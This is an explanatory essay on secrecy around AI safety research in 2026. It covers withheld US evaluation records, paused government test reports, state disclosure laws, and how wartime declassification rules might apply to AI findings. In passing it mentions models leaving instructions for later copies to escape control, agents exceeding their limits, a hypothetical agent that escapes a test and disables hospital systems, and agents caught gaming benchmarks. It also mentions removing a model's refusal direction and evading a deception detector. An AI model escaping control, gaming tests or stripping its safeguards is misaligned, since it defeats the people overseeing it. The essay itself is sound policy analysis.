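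The science office soon released 132 pages. Protect Democracy shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus, who found almost everything blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the pages showed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussion.

On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four items: the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies joined GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had also ordered in June. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of it, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September.

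Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the government's letter and the index of withheld records that came with it. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
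| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers legal advice and internal deliberations. The index listed no record of the GOLD EAGLE terms.

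By claiming Exemption 1, the government asserted that at least part of the framework was classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim. Officials had also shown the framework to companies, but it could still have been classified, because the government can share classified information with company staff who hold clearances. The claim that the trusted partners' names were classified is more surprising, because officials had derived the names from private business records, the customer lists that AI companies submitted.

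Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. Her objection could be partly met on the benchmark, because publishing the threshold could help developers evade it, but that doesn't explain why the legal basis for the framework should be secret. The Army also classified its first declassification guide in 1946, but it had already described the recommendations behind the guide in a press release.

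### Test reports that stopped appearing

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. Its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI).

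On 9 June, a week after Trump signed his order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models for the government.

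The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. But members of both parties treated the halt as real. In a letter of 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask what justified blocking the reports (Khanna, 2026). If officials only wanted to wait until agencies had carried out the order, they could have lifted the pause in August, when the framework was ready.

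No account of the halt mentions classification. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. Officials therefore seem to be withholding the reports without having classified them. A future director could release the reports without declassifying them, unless they drew on classified material.

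The centre still publishes some of its research, so the Associated Press's statement that it has stopped is too broad. It completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published the findings. According to *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Later in July, the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on another Chinese model. The centre's list of publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

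The same NIST list includes two joint British and American tests of unreleased models, both from when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. Every model named in the later entries is Chinese. So the centre was already telling the public little about new American models when the June instruction came. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

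Even the reports on Chinese models may be less complete than before. Citing news stories, Khanna complained that the reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to publish such findings "as appropriate".

A shortage of people and money could explain some of the gaps. The centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent director in November. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics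 feared this could lead officials to alter or mute findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

### Guidance that is still public

The government continues to publish methods for testing AI and handling accidents. In October CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, systems that can take actions on a computer on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that it wasn't told to take and that exceed its operator's limits. It advises companies to monitor for unexpected activity, keep the evidence, shut the activity down, and check that their containment works before restarting the agent. The last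 two practices are to notify the government and share information publicly.

The NSA runs the classified benchmark, but it also helped write this research-based advice on preventing harm from AI for anyone to read. It evidently does not regard the whole subject as secret.

On 2 November NIST announced a report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which more than 400 people had attended. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers subjects including gaps in preparedness and the responsibilities of the organisations involved. Three weeks later CAISSI published a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system. One simple method is to give two groups the same task, let only one group use the system, and compare their results. NIST will accept public comments on the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until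 22 February 2027. Outside researchers can therefore learn how the centre thinks such tests should work, even if they cannot see what it found when it tested a particular American model.

Britain's AI Security Institute also publishes results. Its Frontier AI Trends Report describes tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. A White House instruction to an American agency does not bind the British institute, which might still hesitate to publish results it obtained jointly with the Americans.

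### What companies keep confidential

AI companies publish a good deal of safety research, but they mostly decide for themselves what to release. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents involving the companies' models. The Next Web reports that both letters began with the complaint that the company had disclosed some information but had not released the relevant logs.

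In their letter to OpenAI, the lawmakers asked 23 questions and set a deadline of 24 August. They wanted to know when the company could have stopped the incident, and whether any model had left instructions to help later copies escape its controls. Logs could help outside researchers answer such questions without relying on the company's summary, but they might also expose customers' data or weaknesses the company had not yet repaired.

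The letters show that the lawmakers had not been able to obtain the logs, but not whether the companies were withholding an important safety finding or only details of one they had already described. A company does not need an official to declassify its logs before releasing them, but no official schedule requires anyone to reconsider keeping them secret.

### The cryptography results

The most dramatic dispute over secrecy in late 2026 was about mathematics that could weaken encryption. Many encryption systems depend on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a practical time. Anyone who found such a method could read messages that the encryption was supposed to protect.

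At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making much faster progress on such problems than they had expected. They had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the discussions had been going on privately since the summer. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

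The administration asked the companies to pause work on these problems. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had complied.

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the two companies said that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers and posed no immediate threat. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

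The statement was a partial disclosure, like the Smyth Report. The companies revealed that the weaknesses existed and named the newer systems that were safe, so that organisations would know what to switch to, but they withheld the mathematics. The NSA had published a warning and guidelines for companies a few days earlier. As with the Smyth Report, a rival benefits from knowing that a line of research can succeed, but the companies could hardly have explained why old encryption urgently needed replacing without revealing this.

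Whether a pause makes the public safer depends on how close other researchers are to the same results. A pause could give organisations time to replace their encryption before anyone can attack it if those researchers are far behind, but if they are close, it gives defenders less time to learn which systems are weak. Outsiders cannot judge how close they are while the results are secret. Restricting access to the findings reduces the risk of theft without requiring the companies to pause their research.

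These are dangerous results that researchers obtained with AI, not findings about how to make AI safe, so the request to pause does not show that the government wants to suppress safety findings. The two subjects overlap in the companies' safeguards, because research on preventing a model from helping with an attack is AI safety research, and a full account of it might have to describe the attack.

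### What the law lets the government classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classification. Officials may classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

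These rules do not cover most privately produced AI research. Suppose a university researcher with private funding finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers. She can publish it, and an official cannot classify it. If the NSA had paid for the work, the agency could classify the result because it was produced for the government, provided the other conditions were met.

Tests of the same AI model can be classified or unclassified, depending on who runs them. If Anthropic and the NSA both test an Anthropic model, the NSA can classify its results, and Anthropic can still publish its own. But if the NSA shares its classified results with Anthropic's cleared staff, they are not allowed to publish them. The company might then hesitate to publish similar findings of its own for fear of confirming the NSA's.

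The government can restrict the release of some private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if it did not fund the invention. The order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. The Act would not apply to a researcher who published a paper without seeking a patent. Export controls can restrict sending unpublished technology abroad, but they generally do not apply to published research. AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data, the category that makes atomic weapons information secret from the start. However, a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon could contain Restricted Data.

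Trump's June order made one government testing process classified but did not extend classification to private AI research. Section 3(c) rules out reading the part on testing as authority for a mandatory licence to develop, publish or release a model. According to the Congressional Research Service, a related presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, encourages national security agencies and companies to work together on securing AI, possibly through joint testing and research. The memorandum did not change the general classification rules either, but more joint work could mean that more results count as produced for the government.

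Officials can also get companies to keep quiet by asking them to. VandeHei, without naming his sources, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. The Congressional Research Service does mention publicly that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has reason to agree to secrecy even when no law requires it.

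### What companies must disclose

State laws, by contrast, require more disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of those risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers. The public can therefore read how OpenAI proposes to judge whether a model is too dangerous, but cannot read how the federal government makes that judgment.

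New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

These duties cover much less than a company's research. California's incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will see only anonymised summaries, which the office must produce each year from 2027. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A model that escapes its controls counts if it causes death or injury, or if it deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke out of a test environment without doing either might not qualify.

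California also lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could therefore omit a classified NSA assessment from its published documents without breaking state law.

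## Which classified AI safety findings would return to the open literature?

If a government classified AI safety research during a war and later followed American practice of the 1940s, general theories would probably return to the open literature first. Some methods and test results would follow. Officials would hold back exact test questions and unfixed weaknesses for as long as someone could exploit them. Accounts of embarrassing accidents would meet the written rules for release but might come out last. This forecast relies on analogy with a few famous cases, so it can suggest which outcomes are more likely but not when they would happen.

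Suppose the United States goes to war with a country that also has advanced AI. The government pays the leading AI companies for their safety research, which lets it classify the results, and it classifies all of them. The war ends after three years, and a committee like Tolman's has to recommend what to release.

### Six findings under the 1945 rules

Smyth's rules allowed a fact to be released only if it was worth publishing and was either within outsiders' reach or of little help in making a bomb. For AI, the bomb condition would become little help in building or misusing a dangerous system. Tolman's committee weighed the benefits of release to science and technology against the harm to military security, diplomacy and patents.

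| Finding | Smyth's rules | Tolman's criteria | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of how training shapes a model's aims | Pass | Release | Public within a few years |
| Method for reading a model's internal workings | **Close call** | **Close call** | General method within a few years, military uses much later |
| Summary test results | Pass | **Close call** | Old models soon, current models only as broad ratings |
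| Exact test questions | Fail | Withhold while the test is in use | Secret until the test is retired, and often afterwards |
| Details of an unrepaired weakness | **Close call** | Withhold | Public after repair |
| Account of an embarrassing accident | Pass | Release | Possibly decades, unless an inquiry or a leak intervenes |

The theory might use the tasks and rewards in a model's training to predict whether the model will learn to do what its users want or only to get high scores. Like Shannon's theory of ciphers, it would interest scientists without revealing which systems the government used. But armies want obedient AI too, so the theory could help a rival build more reliable weapons. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also discusses Groves's critics, who worried more about general outlines than technical details, so they might have wanted to release the theory last.

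According to Quist, when the AEC considered doubtful items in 1950, it asked whether release would help the American atomic programme more than a potential enemy's. That test counts any help to the enemy against release. But if a rival lost control of a powerful AI system, the damage could spread to other countries, so Americans might benefit if the rival used American safety theory. This makes the case for releasing such theory stronger than the 1945 rules suggest.

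The method for reading a model's internal workings is harder to judge. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can subtract the average activations for many truthful answers from the average for many deceptive ones to get a direction, d. To check a new answer with activations a, they multiply each number in a by the matching number in d and add up the products. A high total, a · d, suggests deception.

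Engineers can use much the same arithmetic to change a model. If they find and remove the direction that accompanies refusals of dangerous requests, the model may stop refusing them. A rival could also train its models until the published detector no longer flagged them. A committee would probably publish the general method but withhold how the armed forces had used it, as officials did with radar.

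Summary results easily meet Smyth's rules, because readers need them to understand the project and a percentage gives little help to someone building a dangerous system. But results for a current model also show how strong the country's AI is. Tolman's committee treated bomb stockpiles as a matter for the President and Congress for much the same reason. Old results should become less sensitive, as old stockpile figures did.

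Officials could publish summaries or ratings before the full findings are released. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that companies give full results to a government institute, which would prepare a public summary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a standard rating system and recommends telling readers what access the evaluators had. A "low risk" rating deserves less confidence after one day's access than after a month's.

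Exact test questions do not qualify for release because readers can understand a project without them, and a developer who has them can train a model to pass the test. Some would remain sensitive even after the test was retired. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests of models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve national security information that could leak to a partner.

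Smyth's rules work badly for an unrepaired weakness, such as a string of words that switches off a model's safeguards. The weakness could have scientific interest, and fifteen scientists could probably find it within a year, so it might qualify for release before anyone repairs it. The drafters had no reason to plan for repairs, since nobody can repair a fact of physics. In software security, researchers usually tell the maker first and publish after the repair. But if anyone can download the model, nobody can repair every copy, so the right time to publish might never come.

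The accident might involve an AI agent that escaped a test and shut down a hospital's computers after managers had dismissed a warning. Readers would need to know this to understand the project, and it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Tolman's criteria did not include embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, although an official could claim that the story would weaken America's position in international talks. The plutonium injection records also qualified for release in 1946, but the AEC suppressed them.

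These verdicts assume that Smyth's rules required only one of the last two groups of conditions. Quist reads the rules as requiring both. On his reading, the summary results and the accident would fail because outsiders could not deduce them, and the theory would pass only if competent scientists could have worked it out from what they already knew.

### Where the analogy weakens

Rivalry may outlast the war and delay release. Tolman's committee met after Germany and Japan had surrendered, but it still tied the release of its middle class of topics to the chance of another war. If the AI war ended in a ceasefire and the same rival kept competing, officials could postpone the release of comparable AI findings indefinitely. Rivalry doesn't always prevent publication, though, since McGraw-Hill sold the radar books as the Cold War began. The theory would therefore be less affected than the reading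 method or the results for current models.

A finding may also describe a weakness in a model still in use. This could prolong secrecy while the model is in use, but it could also shorten it, because a company may retire an AI model within a few years. The finding could then be harmless, unless the company built the next model in the same way and the weakness carried over. By contrast, the mass of a neutron never goes out of date, and simple bomb designs became more sensitive as new states sought weapons.

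OSRD spread its research across many universities and firms, and many of its scientists wanted to publish. A wartime AI programme might instead depend on a handful of companies, which could keep a finding as a trade secret after officials declassified it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in the MATS research programme, suggests that a company might do this to be known as the only safe developer or to prepare for stricter laws before its competitors. It might also hide a safety technique that it thought too expensive to use.

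The evidence that companies do this is mostly anecdotal. The essay cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and former OpenAI employees who gave differing accounts of pressure not to publish. Its author thinks that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety work. Either way, declassification would remove only one obstacle to publication.

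Finally, the staff might never return to universities. Veterans of the Radiation Laboratory taught microwave techniques to students who had never seen the wartime reports, but AI researchers could move between companies instead. A former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", so knowledge might reach competitors without being published. If AI agents had done much of the research, fewer people could explain the files.

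### How AI changes the rule about fifteen scientists

Smyth's rules allowed the release of discoveries that fifteen scientists in a college laboratory could make within a year. At 2,000 hours each, that is 30,000 hours of work. AI agents could supply that many hours at much lower cost, but the rule depends on whether the agents could make the same discoveries.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence. They asked AI agents to reduce ten measurable faults in AI models, including deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent consulted earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and posted the result for the others to build on.

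The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents then had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one and 20 percent on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent. If it made no improvement on one, it would score zero however well it did on the other. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

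The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. If fixes carry over from one model to another, some weaknesses may too, which is a reason to be cautious about releasing the secrets of retired models.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each given up to eight hours, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the researchers, according to Anthropic.

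The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and revise their methods while the humans could not. The agents' winning result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look somewhat better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, the 30,000 hours in Smyth's rule would cost $120,000 for agents and $4.5 million for people. The agents' figure excludes the computers used for training. Anthropic reported that agents in an earlier experiment of its own worked for 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000, including training, or $22 an hour. At that rate, 30,000 hours would cost $660,000. An agent's hour may achieve more or less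 than a scientist's, but a college could plausibly afford a very large search.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a test of rediscovery. An agent based on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it reached 65 percent on a combined safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent came close to the result of the company's own training, though not necessarily by the same method. But outsiders would not have had the early version, which had already received some safety training.

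All these faults had benchmarks, so an agent could quickly check whether a method worked. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to open-ended work that is hard to check. A theory of how training shapes a model's aims could be work of that kind. The agents also relied on published research. In a test on one fault, removing their initial literature review reduced their score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, although each figure came from a single run. Wartime secrecy might therefore make rediscovery harder by leaving agents less published research to start from.

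None of these experiments measured how often agents can rediscover a particular secret. A company could test this by taking a safety method it had kept private for a year, giving agents only the research published before the discovery, and seeing whether they found the same method. Until someone runs such a test, the possibility that agents could easily rediscover a secret is a reasonable argument for releasing methods that a benchmark can check, but a weaker one for releasing theories.

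The possibility of rediscovery gives no reason to release the other findings. Agents can't use experiments to rediscover the exact wording of a secret test or what happened in an accident. They may well find an unrepaired weakness, but that is a reason to repair it quickly.

Cheap experiments also make it easier to work out what officials have removed from a published paper. The Philadelphia physicists guessed that a bomb could use implosion but could not test the idea. If a company publishes a safety method and its score with one training step removed, other researchers can try possible steps on an open model until one reproduces the score. If, for illustration, each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 150 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 percent.

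Officials would then have less to gain from removing a single step. They could withhold the score too, which would make the paper much less useful, or publish everything and accept that a determined reader would have found the step anyway. They could also try to stop outsiders from doing the research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses making AI research secret from the start, like Restricted Data, and points out that people can develop AI and share research on personal computers, which would make such a rule hard to enforce.

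### The argument over secret safety work

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. He expected the first developer to keep its AGI secret for months, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether the AI was trustworthy. He also expected a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He noted that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

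Kokotajlo once thought that openness would speed up a dangerous race, but he changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race almost as hard without it. He wanted companies to publish their arguments that their systems were safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies used internally. He accepted that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he did not want terrorists to get the models themselves.

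In July 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described on the blog Planned Obsolescence how secrecy had affected work on a public report about the risk that companies could lose control of their AI. The companies could redact the information they supplied, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss all of it. When those employees could finally talk to more people, considerations came up that they had missed. This is one participant's account, but it shows how secrecy can weaken a safety assessment as well as delay its publication.

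The same writer welcomed a proposal to open almost all AI research to the public, but conceded that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* makes a narrower proposal, that companies publish their methods for aligning AI with human intentions but keep private their methods for making it more capable. The two are hard to tell apart. The essay on closed-door research gives the example of training models on human feedback, which researchers intended as a safety technique but which also made chatbots commercially successful.

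Most arguments for secrecy concern particular kinds of information. That essay opposes hoarding safety research for commercial gain, but supports withholding details of successful attacks on released models and safety work that could make AI more capable. It also mentions that later models may train on published descriptions of AI misbehaviour and become more likely to behave that way. The author doubts that this risk, which is peculiar to AI, outweighs the benefits of publishing.

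Secrecy does not necessarily prevent inventive research. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) point out in *Secret Innovation* that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived satellites, lithium-iodine batteries and the internet. But we can't tell from these successes how often such teams fail, or whether their judgments about safety are sound.

In the 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the government to take more control of AI because the security risks are real and companies' assurances will not satisfy officials. He does not welcome this, arguing that once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to make policy, and outsiders cannot check that claim. He wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators to share the authority.

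The cryptography discoveries of late 2026 divided opinion along similar lines. VandeHei thought the companies' cooperation with the government looked like "smart, proactive thinking". Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack, and favoured open research with responsible disclosure. Both positions allow some delay before publishing a weakness, but they differ on whether the government should discourage people from looking for one.

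The writers on AI safety disagree most about releasing theories and methods, because the case for secrecy depends on what rivals already know. Secrecy could delay a rival that is years behind, but if spies or AI agents would supply the finding anyway, it mainly keeps the finding from the public and outside scientists. None of the writers defends hiding an accident merely because it is embarrassing. The essay on closed-door research comes closest, by allowing a short delay for early findings that might cause false alarm.

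### Arrangements that would change the outcome

**Scientist reviewers** would matter most for the theory and the reading method, which require the most technical judgment. Wagner and Simon (2026), writing about scientific contacts with China, propose that practising researchers help decide which fields are sensitive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that a committee make each decision to withhold alignment research. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and at least one outside expert.

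Reviewing findings for release would take up the time of qualified AI researchers, who are already scarce. Many of them also work for the companies that own the findings or for their competitors. The government could use its own experts, but VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous behaviour. Relying on the NSA would leave release to an agency that had helped impose the secrecy.

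**Clearance by outline**, which worked well for the radar books, would also suit a book about completed AI safety research. It would work less well for new experiments, since officials would have to decide before anyone knew the results. According to Quist, the AEC dealt with this problem in 1952 by letting contractors start some projects without secrecy even though the work might later produce Restricted Data. This approach could expose a sensitive result before anyone has classified it. Clearance by outline may also leave no draft to show what officials cut.

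**Money for writing up results** would help most with the reading method, whose details might be scattered through internal reports. AI may make the writing cheaper than it was for the radar authors. Before testing a method, each agent in the August study wrote a short paper explaining the method's purpose, data and training settings, and a monitor rejected the paper if it did not match the code. A wartime project that required such papers would have a usable record when it ended.

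Someone would still have to choose which findings to publish and check them. The August study alone produced 1,601 methods, and its monitors caught cheating in 39 cases. In ten of these, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, so reviewers would need to check more than the scores. This work would mainly require months of researchers' time, which companies would rather spend on new models. Money would do little to get the test questions or the weakness published, because officials would withhold those for what they contain.

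Review dates would keep officials from forgetting about a secret once the reason for it had ended. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a public log that would list each restriction, the kind of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members who approved the restriction. For some findings, an event would work better than a date. Officials could review test questions when the test is retired, and a weakness when the company has fixed it.

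Regular reviews take labour, and hurried ones release secrets by mistake, as the Los Alamos review of 1973 did. A rival can also learn from a public log where something is missing, and could use AI agents to search for it. Officials could describe the withheld material in broader terms, but that would make the log less useful to the public.

**A ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment** matters most for the accident. The United States already has such a ban, but outsiders can seldom tell when officials break it. Enforcing it would require an independent body with access to the classified accident files. Leicht suggests stronger protection for whistleblowers and a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a crash but does not regulate airlines.

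Such investigators would need to see secrets unrelated to any wrongdoing, so more people could leak them. The government might face lawsuits, and a rival could use the report as propaganda. Staff who expected publication might also write less down, leaving investigators a poorer record of the next accident. Investigators could reduce that last problem by promising not to punish people who promptly reported their own mistakes, but some people responsible for serious harm would then go unpunished.
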